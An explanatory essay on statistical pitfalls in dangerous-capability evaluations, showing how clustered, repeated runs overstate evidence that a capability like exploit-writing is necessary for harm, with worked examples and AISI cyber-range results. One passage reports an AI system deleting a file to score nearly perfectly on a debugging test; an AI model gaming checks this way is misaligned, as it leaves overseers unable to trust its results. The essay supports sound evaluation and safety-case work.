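# How clustered and repeated evaluation runs overstate the evidence that a capability is necessary for harm

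## What does it mean for every harmful success to require a capability?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something seriously harmful, such as breaking into a computer network or helping an amateur build a weapon. AI companies and government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, conduct these tests, usually in simulation. The evaluator puts a model into a scaffold (the prompts, tools, memory and control loop that turn a language model into an agent), gives it a task and scores the attempt as a success or a failure. Each attempt is called a run, and a run that completes the harmful task is called a harmful success.

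Evaluation runs are cheap once the testing setup is in place. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) completed 21,730 runs for about $40,000. The runs all came from nine models and nine benchmarks, which covered coding, web navigation, science and customer service.

A necessity claim is a claim that no harmful success occurs without a given capability. Suppose the harmful task is to take over a simulated company server, and only some of the models tested can write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). Those models sometimes take over the server, while the others never do in hundreds of runs. An evaluator might conclude that no system takes over the server unless it can write exploits. This conclusion goes well beyond the data, since it covers models and attacks that nobody has tried. How strongly the runs support it depends on how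 many separate pieces of evidence they contain, which can be very few even in hundreds of runs.

### Necessary, sufficient, or only helpful

*Analysis of necessity*, a textbook chapter on set-based methods in social science, takes two equivalent definitions from Braumoeller and Goertz. X is necessary for Y if X is always present when Y occurs, or equivalently, if Y does not occur without X. By contrast, X is sufficient for Y if Y always occurs when X is present.

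*Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)* (Dul, 2026) uses university admission to show how a necessary condition differs from other factors. A high-school diploma is necessary because an applicant without one is not admitted, however motivated they are. It is not sufficient, since universities reject many applicants who have one. Motivation makes people more likely to enter a PhD program, but some highly motivated people fail to get in and some less motivated people succeed.

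If C is the capability and S is harmful success, then C is necessary when P(S | not C) = 0, meaning that systems without the capability have no chance of success. C is sufficient when P(S | C) = 1. The two are positively correlated when P(S | C) is greater than P(S | not C), even though some systems with the capability can fail and some without it can succeed.

Much of what researchers learn from agent transcripts (step-by-step records of runs) is of this last, correlational kind. On three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that took explicit steps to verify their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. Those percentages can be calculated only if agents that skipped the check also succeeded some of the time. Verification was therefore correlated with success on those benchmarks but not necessary for it.

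An experimenter can get closer to showing that a prerequisite is necessary by removing it, instead of waiting for a system that happens to lack it. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) reports such an experiment on multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. When the other prerequisites of a task were correct, one incorrect prerequisite removed a substantial fraction of the successes (a measured loss of 0.27 to 0.73). When the others were incorrect, correcting one recovered almost none of the failures (at most 0.02). No prerequisite was close to sufficient alone. It is less clear whether any was strictly necessary, because losing a large fraction of successes doesn't show that every success required the prerequisite.

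### The empty cell

Sorting every run by whether the system has the capability and whether the run succeeded gives a table with four cells.

| | Harmful success | No harmful success |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability present** | runs possible | runs possible |
| **Capability absent** | no runs, if the necessity claim is true | runs possible |

A claim that a condition is necessary for an outcome predicts only that no case will have the outcome without the condition. *Analysis of necessity* gives an example with 60 cases that have the condition, 37 of which also have the outcome. The other 23 keep the correlation from being perfect, but they are consistent with necessity because no case in the example has the outcome without the condition.

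A harmful success by a system that lacks the capability is an exception, and one genuine exception refutes a strict necessity claim. Dul would first check whether the odd case comes from an error in measurement or case selection, and would correct or discard it if so. Dul also allows a softer reading, in which a condition is "almost always" necessary and a few real exceptions may stand. *Analysis of necessity* raises the similar question of whether the evidence is still overwhelming when a hundred cases obey the rule and one breaks it. It may be in a study of democracies. But when a company is about to release a model to millions of people, a single real exception shows that the harm can happen without the supposed prerequisite, and somebody may cause it that way again.

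Exceptions tend to come from routes nobody planned for. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a debugging test in which the score depended on matching the contents of a file. The AI system deleted the file, output an empty string and got a nearly perfect score. A similar trick could also put runs in the lower-left cell, and the evaluator would then have to judge whether it would work outside the simulation.

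The cell can also be empty for reasons that have little to do with necessity. Every language model can produce text, so "producing text" passes as a necessary condition for any harm a language model might do, but only because the whole lower row is empty. The models without the capability may also be weaker at everything. Exploit-writing might then be only a marker of general strength, and the missing successes would have some other cause. Dul points out that the same observed pattern can reflect a real cause, an unobserved third factor or chance. If it reflects a third factor, a future model that cannot write exploits but is strong in every other way might still take the server.

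### What evaluators do with necessity claims

Nobody can test every ability of a model against every route to harm, so evaluators use necessity claims to narrow down what to test. Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to work out the threat first and then prioritise the capabilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker. These include capabilities that act as "critical bottlenecks", those that deal with the most challenging parts of the work, and those that let an attack scale up. Their example is an insider, a software developer employed at a piece of critical infrastructure. The insider already knows the target and doesn't need help scouting it from outside, so the capability left to prioritise is moving from one system to another within the network. A bottleneck in this sense depends on the scenario, because attackers differ in what they can already do without the model.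 Gekker and colleagues also grant that many threats have several paths to harm, so "bottleneck" should not be read as "strictly necessary" without further argument.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses "bottleneck" even more loosely, for a stage of an attack that presents significant hurdles, measured by the time, effort and knowledge the stage has traditionally required. An attacker with enough money can get past a stage that demands a lot of these. Dul reserves the term for a condition whose absence blocks the outcome and which nothing else can replace. Only that kind of bottleneck implies an empty cell.

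Necessity claims matter most in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes one kind, the inability argument. A red team (testers who play the attacker) identifies strategies that would cause unacceptable harm, then designs proxy tasks to stand in for them. The necessity claim is that a system unable to do the proxy tasks would also be unable to carry out the strategies. If the system fails the tasks even after being trained to succeed at them, the conclusion is that it cannot do the harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies the same reasoning to cyberattacks, moving from a risk model (who attacks what, and how) to proxy tasks and then to evaluations. The safety case of Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, rests on the premise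 that two capabilities are prerequisites for a certain kind of harm.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a company policy, relies on the same step. It defines its critical capability levels as the "minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm by the main foreseeable paths. It treats a model below all its thresholds as an acceptable risk because such a model should lack the capabilities that the harmful scenarios require.

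Google sets these levels by analysing foreseeable paths to harm, not by counting runs. Its analysts could miss a path, and test runs by systems that lack the capability are a natural place to look for one. When hundreds of such runs produce no harmful success, the premise looks safer, and so the empty cell comes to serve as evidence for it.

### Recording the capability once per model or once per run

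There are two ways to decide which row of the table each run belongs in. One is to measure the capability once per model, on a separate benchmark, and give all of that model's runs the same label. The other is to read each transcript and note whether the model showed the capability in that run.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) works with estimates of the first kind. It uses item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each test item's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers, and gives each model one value per domain. The study then tests whether transcripts of correctly solved easy items can predict that value. A language model that compared transcripts in pairs did best, with an error 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline with no access to the transcripts. However, when calibrated on models from late 2024, the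 method underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. An evaluator who trusted it would have put some capable models in the row for models that lack the capability, and a harmful success by one of them would have wrongly looked like an exception.

Kapoor and colleagues did the second kind of recording. They had a language model go through 1,634 transcripts and flag behaviours such as self-correction run by run, and they manually checked a sample of the flags.

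The same run can be classified differently depending on whether the capability is recorded per model or per run. Suppose a model that can write exploits gets into a server by guessing a password instead. The per-model record lists this as a harmful success with the capability present. In the per-run record, it counts against the claim that harm requires the capability, because the model didn't use it. The first method in effect tests whether a system must have the capability to cause harm, while the second tests whether an attack must use it. The argument "this model lacks the capability, so it cannot do the harm" depends on the first claim.

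Whether the capability label belongs to the model or to the run also determines what counts as an observation. If it belongs to the model, the fortieth run of a model that lacks the capability is another observation of the same system. If it belongs to the run, it can vary between runs of the same model, and the run has a better claim to be the unit, although it still shares its model and task with other runs. A published figure shows how easy it is to confuse the units. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines a result from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Four in 328 is a sound rate per prompt, but users receive responses, and the card doesn't report enough to calculate the rate per response.

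### An invented example

In this invented example, an evaluator tests ten models on eight harmful tasks, with five attempts at each task and the same scaffold throughout, for a total of 10 × 8 × 5 = 400 runs. A separate benchmark has shown, once for each model, whether it has the capability in question, such as exploit-writing.

The models fall into four families, where models in the same family share a developer, training data or a parent model. Families A and B have three models each, and all six have the capability. Families C and D have two models each, and all four lack it.

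| | Harmful success | No harmful success | All runs | Models | Models with at least one harmful success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability present** (families A, B) | 72 | 168 | 240 | 6 | 6 |
| **Capability absent** (families C, D) | 0 | 160 | 160 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | 72 | 328 | 400 | 10 | 6 |

The capability is not sufficient, since models that have it fail in 168 of 240 runs. The lower-left cell is empty, meaning no run succeeded without the capability, which is what we would expect if it were necessary. If three of the 160 runs in the lower row had succeeded, the success rates would be 30% with the capability and about 2% without it. The capability would still correlate strongly with success, but it would not be strictly necessary.

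*Analysis of necessity* gives a formula for how well data fit a necessity claim, which divides the number of successes with the condition by the number of all successes. Here that is 72 / (72 + 0) = 1, the highest possible score. The formula doesn't include the failures in the lower row, so the score would be 1 whether 16 capability-lacking runs had failed or 16,000. The score describes the data correctly, but it doesn't measure how hard anyone looked for an exception.

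Systems without the capability tried and failed 160 times, which looks like a lot of evidence that the capability is necessary for harm. Standard statistical tests can turn such a count into a bound on the rate of exceptions, but the simplest ones assume that the runs are independent.

Two runs are independent, as coin tosses are, if the result of one does not help predict the result of the other once the overall success rate is known. Asking one student the same exam question five times does not produce independent results, because if she did not know the answer the first time, she will very probably not know it the fifth time either. Five wrong answers from her therefore provide little more evidence about her class than one does. Researchers sometimes account for this. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), each model attempted each of fifteen tasks five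 times in each test condition, and the analysis takes the task as its unit because attempts at the same task are not independent.

Runs can resemble one another because they share a model, a model family, a task or a scaffold. All four kinds of sharing occur in the invented data, where the 160 failures come from four models in two families, working on the same eight tasks in a single scaffold.

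## How strong would the evidence be if all runs were independent?

This section treats all 400 runs in the invented example as independent. They aren't, but the standard tests of necessity all assume some form of independence, and making that assumption shows the most these runs could establish.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a run succeeds when the model lacks the capability. The strict necessity claim is that p = 0. Failures alone can rule out larger values of p, but they cannot prove that p = 0, since a very small p would also produce a long series of failures.

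One run fails with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, n runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any higher than this, fewer than one evaluation in twenty would end without a success. When n is large, p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

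The four models that lack the capability failed in all 160 of their runs. The upper bound on their success rate is about 1.9%, whether calculated with the exact formula (1.85%) or the shortcut (1.88%). Even at that low rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts could expect about 19 successes. The bound also falls slowly as runs accumulate. Reaching 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a success.

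Raising 1 − p to the power of 160 is correct only if the runs were independent, meaning that each was a separate chance for an exception to appear.

### The exact test

The rule of three uses only the lower row of the table. Fisher's exact test uses both rows. It assumes that the capability makes no difference to success, so that the 72 successes are distributed at random over the 400 runs, and gives the probability that all 72 fall among the 240 runs by capable models.

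The first success lands in a capable run with probability 240/400. That leaves 239 capable runs among the remaining 399, so the second also lands in one with probability 239/399, and so on down to 169/329 for the last. The probability that all 72 successes land in capable runs is the product of these fractions, about 6.5 × 10^-19, or less than one in a billion billion.

A p-value this small is evidence against the assumption that the capability makes no difference, but the exact test can hardly distinguish a necessary capability from a very helpful one. Three exceptions in the lower row would make the strict claim of necessity false, yet the p-value would still be below 10^-14.

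The calculation also treats every way of placing 72 successes among 400 runs as equally likely. That assumption fails when successes come in batches because one model is good at one task. The same calculation gives a far less extreme figure when applied to ten models instead of 400 runs.

### Starting from the successes

Political scientists face a similar problem when they ask, for example, whether every social revolution needs a prior crisis of the state. Many of them start from the cases in which the outcome occurred. Bear Braumoeller and Gary Goertz's *The Methodology of Necessary Conditions* (2000) presents a binomial test that uses this approach.

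The relevant cases in the evaluation are the 72 harmful successes, all of which came from models with the capability. If such models produced a fraction c of all successes, and the successes were independent, the chance of seeing 72 out of 72 would be c^72. If the capability had nothing to do with success, c would be 60%, because models with the capability made 60% of the runs, and the chance would be about 10^-16. Setting c^72 to 5% gives c = 95.9%, so up to 4.1% of successes could still come from models that lack the capability.

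The binomial formula can also allow for mistakes in the records. Suppose there were 75 successes, three of them apparent exceptions, and that scoring or labelling errors make a success look like an exception 2% of the time. Errors alone would then produce three or more apparent exceptions about 19% of the time, so three would not be enough to reject necessity. But with only three transcripts to check, an evaluator would do better to read them than to rely on this calculation.

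The earlier 1.9%, from the rule of three, is an upper bound on how often models without the capability succeed. The 4.1%, from the binomial bound, is an upper bound on their share of all successes, which depends on how many runs the evaluator gives to each kind of model. Doubling the capable models' runs would produce about 144 successes and lower the binomial bound to 2.1%, even though it would add no tests of models without the capability.

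### Trivial necessity

A test that uses only successes cannot screen out trivial conditions such as "producing text", so Braumoeller and Goertz added a check for them. *Analysis of necessity* describes this check as a chi-squared test on the whole two-by-two table. The researcher treats the condition as trivial if the test cannot reject independence between condition and outcome.

The chi-squared test compares the count in each cell with the count expected if condition and outcome were unrelated. The expected number of successes without the capability is 160 × 72 / 400, or 28.8, and the actual number is zero. The test statistic for the whole table is 58.5, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so exploit-writing is not trivial in this data. The test can't be calculated for "producing text" because the lower row of its table is empty.

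*Analysis of necessity* works through a smaller case, the survival of democracy in 18 countries between the world wars. All eight democracies that survived had high literacy. Of the ten that collapsed, five had high literacy and five did not. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.036, so literacy passes as non-trivial. The result depends on the five countries with low literacy. If the data had included only one of them, there would have been a 43% chance that every survivor had high literacy even if literacy made no difference.

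Whether a condition is trivial also depends on which cases the researcher counts. Air is necessary for fire, but this seems trivial because air is present wherever people try to light one. *Analysis of necessity* points out that someone who could observe the whole universe would see countless places with neither air nor fire, and would find the two strongly associated. An evaluator could strengthen an association in the same way by adding a thousand runs of a spell-checker to the lower row. This would raise the chi-squared statistic without providing any new information about exploit-writing.

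### Dion's Bayesian argument

Dion (1998), in *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study*, argued that a few cases can strongly support a necessity claim. He compared the hypothesis that a state crisis is necessary for revolution, and so precedes every revolution, with the hypothesis that a crisis is not necessary but still precedes half of them. He had no reason to favour either hypothesis, so he gave each a probability of 50%.

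Each revolution that follows a crisis is then twice as likely under the necessity hypothesis as under the alternative. One such case raises the probability of necessity from 50% to 67%, and four raise it to 94%. Five are 2^5 = 32 times as likely under necessity, which raises the probability to 32/33, or 97%. A single revolution without a crisis would reduce it to zero.

Five independent successes, all by models with the capability, would make it 97% likely that the capability is necessary, assuming even prior odds and that half of all successes would show the capability even if it were unnecessary. The result depends heavily on that share. If the share is a, the probability of necessity after k such successes is 1 / (1 + a^k).

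| Share of successes that would show the capability anyway | Successes needed for 95% | Probability of necessity after 72 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 6 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 28 | 99.9% |
| 99% | 293 | 67% |

Dion calculated the required number of cases for 81 combinations of prior and alternative, and noticed the same pattern (his entry for the 90% alternative with even odds is 29, one more than the formula needs). Scepticism about the claim is fairly easy to overcome, since eight cases are enough against the 50% alternative even when starting from a probability of 10%. Ruling out an alternative that closely resembles necessity is much harder. In his example, a critic might say that anyone who looks hard enough can find a state crisis before any revolution. The same objection can be raised against loosely defined capabilities, since nearly every successful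 attack on a server will involve a model that can "write code".

The 99% row matters most for a safety decision, because few people suspect that exploit-writing is irrelevant to taking over a server. A more realistic worry is that one successful run in a hundred gets in some other way. Against that alternative, 72 successes raise the probability that exploit-writing is necessary only from 50% to 67%.

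Dion checked his results with a conventional significance test and reported that 24 cases would be enough to reject a share of 90%. That figure matches a normal approximation, which works badly when every observation is the same. The exact binomial calculation requires 29 cases. The discrepancy is small here, but it shows that an empty cell can make standard formulas unreliable.

The argument also depends on how the researcher finds the cases. Dion recommends a random sample of revolutions, and warns that researchers cannot test whether charismatic leaders are necessary if they choose the sample for anything connected with such leaders. Evaluators can easily make this mistake, because capable models are the interesting ones to test. If every run came from a model with the capability, every success would too, whether or not the capability was necessary.

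Even a proper sample cannot show whether a condition is required for an outcome or merely accompanies it. Dion gives the example of election-night television programmes, which air whenever there is a presidential election and seldom otherwise. They would pass a chi-squared test, although an election could take place without them. His partial remedy is to compare cases that share the outcome but differ in as many other ways as possible. For evaluators, that would mean comparing successes by very different systems. Dion had whole revolutions in mind, but the 72 successes in the invented example come from six models in two families.

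### Capabilities that come in degrees

So far we have assumed that a model either has the capability or lacks it. Real exploit-writing scores vary by degree, so we need to ask how much of the capability a given level of harm requires. Necessary Condition Analysis, which Dul developed for organisational research, can be used to analyse this kind of requirement.

The researcher plots each case as a point, with the condition on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. If a high level of the condition is necessary for a high level of the outcome, the upper left corner should be empty. An ordinary regression line runs through the middle of the points, so a strength in one factor can make up for a weakness in another. Dul instead draws a ceiling line along the upper edge of the points, marking the highest outcome seen at each level of the condition.

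*Data analysis*, a chapter of an online guide to the method, describes two standard ceilings: a step function, suited to data with few levels, and a straight line. The effect size is the empty area above the ceiling divided by the total area in which points could lie, given the lowest and highest values on each axis. The guide treats an effect size above 0.1 as large enough to matter if it is unlikely to be due to chance.

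Four invented models, separate from the running example, have exploit-writing scores of 0, 20, 60 and 100 and success rates of 0%, 10%, 30% and 40%. The whole area is 100 × 40 = 4,000. The ceiling is 0% between scores of 0 and 20, so the empty area above it is 20 × 40 = 800. The ceiling is 10% between 20 and 60 and 30% between 60 and 100, which adds empty areas of 40 × 30 = 1,200 and 40 × 10 = 400. The empty area totals 2,400, so the effect size is 2,400 / 4,000 = 0.6.

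To see whether chance could have produced this, the researcher shuffles the success rates among the models and recalculates the effect size for every possible pairing. The p-value is the proportion of pairings whose effect size is at least as large as the observed one. Four models allow 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 pairings, and only the observed pairing reaches 0.6, so p = 1/24, or 0.042. *Data analysis* notes that four is the smallest number of cases that can give a p-value below 0.05. Ten cases allow 3,628,800 pairings, and for larger samples the software tries a random selection.

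This permutation test assumes that the rows of data are exchangeable, meaning that every pairing of condition and outcome would be equally likely if the two were unrelated. Suppose the evaluator tests the same four models again, gets the same success rates, and enters the results as four more rows. The effect size is still 0.6, but the p-value falls from 0.042 to 1/2,520, or 0.0004, even though there are still only four models. The test treats the two rows for one model as if they could have had different capability scores, which is impossible when each model has a single score.

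Kimmo Sorjonen and colleagues argued that the test does not protect researchers from false positives and does not test necessity. Dul, van der Laan and colleagues replied that it does protect against false positives in the statistical sense of rejecting a true null hypothesis. But the null hypothesis is only that the condition and the outcome are unrelated. An ordinary correlation can also leave the upper left corner emptier than chance would, so a low p-value does not show that the condition is necessary.

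Some political scientists doubt that testing necessity requires special statistics. Clark, Gilligan and Golder, in *A simple multivariate test for asymmetric hypotheses*, argue that standard regression models with interaction terms are enough to test it, and they assume that deterministic tests don't suit the social world. Rosenberg, Knuppe and Braumoeller, in *Unifying the Study of Asymmetric Hypotheses*, reply in effect that the boundary between areas with and without data is worth studying, and that most empirical work misses it. Standard regression also has a practical problem when a cell is empty, because the estimated odds ratio between runs with and without the capability is infinite and the usual estimates and standard errors break down.

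### Do failures count as evidence?

Dion's calculation leaves out the 160 failures by models without the capability, while the rule of three uses only those failures. Political scientists debated this difference in 2002.

Seawright (2002), in *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation*, argued that every case in a carefully defined population is evidence about a necessity claim. He said earlier authors could dismiss some cases only because they assumed that the overall frequency of the condition or the outcome was the same whether the claim was true or false, which he thought was generally inappropriate. When he reanalysed two well-known studies, sampling from all cases gave more confidence in the hypothesis than sampling only from cases with the outcome.

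Clarke (2002), in *The Reverend and the Ravens*, linked the dispute to a puzzle that the philosopher Carl Hempel described in 1945. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A white shoe fits the second sentence, so it seems to support the first, even though shoes seem irrelevant to the color of ravens. Bayesians usually answer that the shoe does support the claim, but only very slightly. Clarke objected that Seawright's method, though Bayesian in form, relied on an assumption that no Bayesian would accept. Braumoeller and Goertz (2002), in *Watching Your Posterior*, called Seawright's argument a fundamental critique of their own procedures and offered a rejoinder.

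Even after the dispute, Goertz and Starr's *Necessary Conditions* (2003) held that not all cases matter in a test of necessity, and that measures such as chi-squared give flawed results because they include the irrelevant ones, according to Carsten Schneider's review of the book. Braumoeller and Goertz's use of chi-squared is compatible with this view because they use it to check whether a condition is trivial, not whether it is necessary.

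A failed run without the capability corresponds to the white shoe. Historians study cases that are already complete, but an evaluator gives a task to a model that lacks the capability and observes the result. The run could succeed and so be an exception, just as someone who walks up to a distant white object could find a white raven. Seawright's conclusion seems right for these evaluations, provided that each failure is weighted by the chance that the run could have succeeded.

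How strongly 160 independent failures support necessity depends on how often runs without the capability would succeed if it were not necessary. If they would succeed 1% of the time, the probability of 160 failures is 20%, compared with 100% if the capability is necessary. Even prior odds then become five to one in favour of necessity, which raises its probability from 50% to 83%. If they would succeed 0.1% of the time, the probability of 160 failures is 85%, and the probability of necessity rises only from 50% to 54%. If something else made success impossible in these runs, they would have failed whether or not the capability is necessary, so the failures don't change the odds.

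Some failures in an evaluation are certain or nearly certain for reasons unrelated to the capability. The simulated server may have crashed, the model may have refused the task, or the task may be too hard for every model. Suppose the models with the capability never solved three of the eight tasks. The models without it made 3 × 20 = 60 of their 160 runs on those three tasks, and those 60 failures provide very little evidence about what exploit-writing adds. Setting them aside leaves 100 failures and an upper bound on p of 3.0% for the remaining tasks.

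Task design can guarantee failure as well. If the simulated server has no weak passwords or careless employees, and the only way in is through a flaw that requires a working exploit, then a model that can't write exploits will always fail. The lower-left cell would stay empty no matter how many runs the evaluator made. Those runs would confirm that this server requires an exploit, which its designer already knew, but they wouldn't show whether a real attacker could get into a real server without one.

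## What do more runs of the same model add?

The 160 failures behind the 1.9% bound came from only four models, with 40 attempts each. An evaluator who wants stronger evidence may be tempted to run the same four models again, since that requires only money and computing time, while other models that lack the capability may be hard to find.

### One label per model

The evaluator in the invented example measured exploit-writing once per model, so the data for the 400 runs include only ten capability measurements. Each model is recorded as having the capability in all of its runs or in none of them, so comparing runs with and without it always means comparing different models.

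Suppose the evaluator doubles the number of attempts at each task, for a total of 800 runs. The estimate of each model's success rate becomes more precise, but there are still only six models with the capability and four without. Even unlimited runs would only give exact success rates for the same ten models.

Extra successes have a similar limitation. Once the evaluator has recorded that a model can write exploits, every later success by that model counts as a success with the capability, whether or not the capability is necessary. The model's first success adds some evidence because it shows that one more successful model has the capability. The next eleven don't test whether the capability is necessary, because none of them could have counted as a success without it.

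Further runs also can't separate exploit-writing from other abilities that the same models have. If the six models that can write exploits can also follow a plan for hours, and the other four can do neither, the table for long-term planning will be identical to the table for exploit-writing, however many runs these ten models make.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into this problem when it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (anyone can download it), on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Over ten runs, the model's average progress matched that of Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that such results don't show why a model stalled. The model may have lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or been unable to sustain a long plan. To separate two such abilities,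 an evaluator needs a model that has only one of them, or an experiment that adds or removes one in the same model.

### Searching for a rare exception

More attempts do help in one way, by revealing rare successes. A model may need many tries before it succeeds once, and an evaluator who stops before then will miss that it can succeed.

The rule of three used a single success rate, p, for all models without the capability. We can split p into two quantities. The exception share, π, is the proportion of these models that could produce a harmful success. The per-attempt exception rate, q, is the chance that a model in that share succeeds on one attempt.

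If the attempts are independent, a model that is capable of an exception fails m times in a row with probability (1 − q)^m. The probability that it shows at least one exception in m attempts is therefore

d = 1 − (1 − q)^m

Now pick a model at random from all those that lack the capability. It is capable of an exception with probability π, and if it is, it shows one with probability d. The evaluator therefore sees an exception from it with probability πd. If the evaluator picks G models independently, the probability that none of them shows an exception is (1 − πd)^G. As with the rule of three, the upper bound is the value that makes this probability 5%:

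(1 − πd)^G = 0.05, so π = (1 − 0.05^(1/G)) / d

The invented example has four models without the capability, and each made 40 attempts, so G = 4 and m = 40. The fourth root of 0.05 is 0.473, so the numerator is 1 − 0.473 = 0.527.

If q is 20%, a model that is capable of an exception will almost certainly show one within 40 attempts, so d is very close to 1 and the upper bound on π is 53%. If q is 5%, d is 87% and the bound rises to 60%. If q is 1%, d is only 33%, and dividing 0.527 by 0.33 gives about 1.6. A proportion can't exceed 1, so the results put no upper bound on π. Even if every model without the capability were capable of an exception, an evaluator who tested four of them 40 times each would see none about 20% of the time.

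The table gives the upper bound on π for four models and different numbers of attempts.

| Chance of success per attempt (q) | 10 attempts per model | 40 attempts | 400 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| 5% | no bound | 60% | 53% | 53% |
| 1% | no bound | no bound | 54% | 53% |

Extra attempts are very useful when exceptions are rare. At q = 1%, 40 attempts per model give no bound, while 400 give a bound of 54%. But the bound never falls below 53%, because even unlimited attempts can only show what these four models can do. Lowering it further takes more models. Sixteen models with ten attempts each would also make 160 runs, and at q = 20% they would lower the bound to 19%. Getting it down to 10% would take at least 29 models, however many attempts each one made.

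The rule of three corresponds to π = 1, where every model without the capability has the same chance of success. If models can differ, the same 160 failures are compatible with a much higher average success rate. Suppose half of the models without the capability could take over the server on one attempt in five, and the other half never could. The average success rate would be 10%, more than five times the 1.9% bound. Yet an evaluator who picked four of these models at random would have about a 6% chance of getting only models that can never succeed, and would then see no successes in any number of runs.

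The formula for d also assumes that all 40 attempts are equally likely to succeed. But in the invented example, the model attempts each of eight tasks five times, and if it fails a task once, it may be likely to fail it again.

### How much results vary between attempts

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured how consistently agents perform when they repeat a question, using two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA has 165 questions that require reasoning and tool use, at three levels of difficulty. FRAMES tests whether a model can find and combine information from several documents, and the study used a random 50 of its 824 questions. In the main experiments, each model tried each question 64 times.

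The study's measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of total variance that lies between clusters of runs, where each cluster is one model's attempts at one question. An ICC of 1 would mean a model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong. An ICC of 0 would mean questions don't differ in difficulty, so a failure on one attempt doesn't help predict the result of the next attempt at the same question.

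| Benchmark | Models | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, levels 1 and 2 | GPT-4o with search | 0.56 and 0.66 |
| GAIA, levels 1 and 2 | GPT-5 with search | 0.77 and 0.75 |
| GAIA, level 3 (hardest) | GPT-4o with search | 0.30 |
| GAIA, level 3 (hardest) | GPT-5 with search | 0.63 |
| FRAMES | Eight setups from five developers | 0.50 to 0.74 |

So in most of these tests, more than half the variance was between questions. Some of the agreement between attempts may come from the setup. The study scored any run over 120 seconds as wrong, so a question that always takes longer would produce 64 identical failures, even if the model could answer it correctly with more time.

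Treating repeated attempts at the same questions as independent can greatly overstate precision. On the easiest level of GAIA, GPT-4o attempted each of 53 questions 64 times, for a total of 3,392 attempts, and answered 22.7% correctly. If those attempts had been independent, the 95% confidence interval would have extended about 1.4 percentage points either side. Mustahsan and colleagues report an interval of 14.0% to 31.4%, or 8.7 points either side, which is about what you would get by treating the 53 question averages as the observations.

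They also calculated that, with 400 runs, using 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than using ten questions 40 times each. That figure assumes that variance between questions is five times the variance within them, a higher ratio than any in their results. With the ICCs they measured on GAIA, the reduction would still be between 61% and 67%.

New tasks also make exceptions easier to find than repeated runs do. Suppose a model that can't write exploits has a 40% chance of success per attempt on one in eight harmful tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate is 5%. If it tried 40 different tasks once each, the probability of finding an exception would be 87%, as in the earlier calculation. If it tried eight randomly chosen tasks five times each, the probability would be only 62%, mainly because a third of such selections would include no task it could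 do.

The study recommends 8 to 16 trials per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, which is roughly where the estimated ICC stabilizes. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate was 0.43 with two trials, 0.31 with 32 and 0.30 with 64. These trial counts are too small to find rare exceptions reliably. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will fail all 32 about 72% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one success requires 299 attempts.

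The clusters in the study are tasks, so these ICCs don't measure how much one model's runs resemble each other compared with runs of other models. On FRAMES, the accuracy of the eight setups ranged from 34% to 77%. A rough calculation from those accuracies, with each setup as a cluster, gives an ICC of about 0.1, far below the values for questions. But these are ordinary questions that all the models sometimes answer correctly. Harmful successes that only a few models can produce could be much more concentrated in those models' runs.

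### Twelve successes from two models

AISI's 32-step attack, "The Last Ones", shows how quickly successes can accumulate even when no new models are tested. The agent starts with access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and has to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the original evaluation used a standard ReAct-style agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting, and gave it common hacking tools.

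In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished in six of ten attempts and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten.

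That makes 12 successes in 30 runs. AISI did not use them to argue that any capability is necessary, but an evaluator easily could. Suppose both models had some capability that half of all successful models would have even if it were unnecessary. Under Dion's method, with even prior odds, 12 independent successes would make it 99.98% likely that the capability is necessary. But the 12 successes came from only two models, one of which was tested at two checkpoints. Counting one success per model lowers the probability to 80%. Counting the two checkpoints separately would raise it to 89%, but that is hard to justify because one is a later version of the other.

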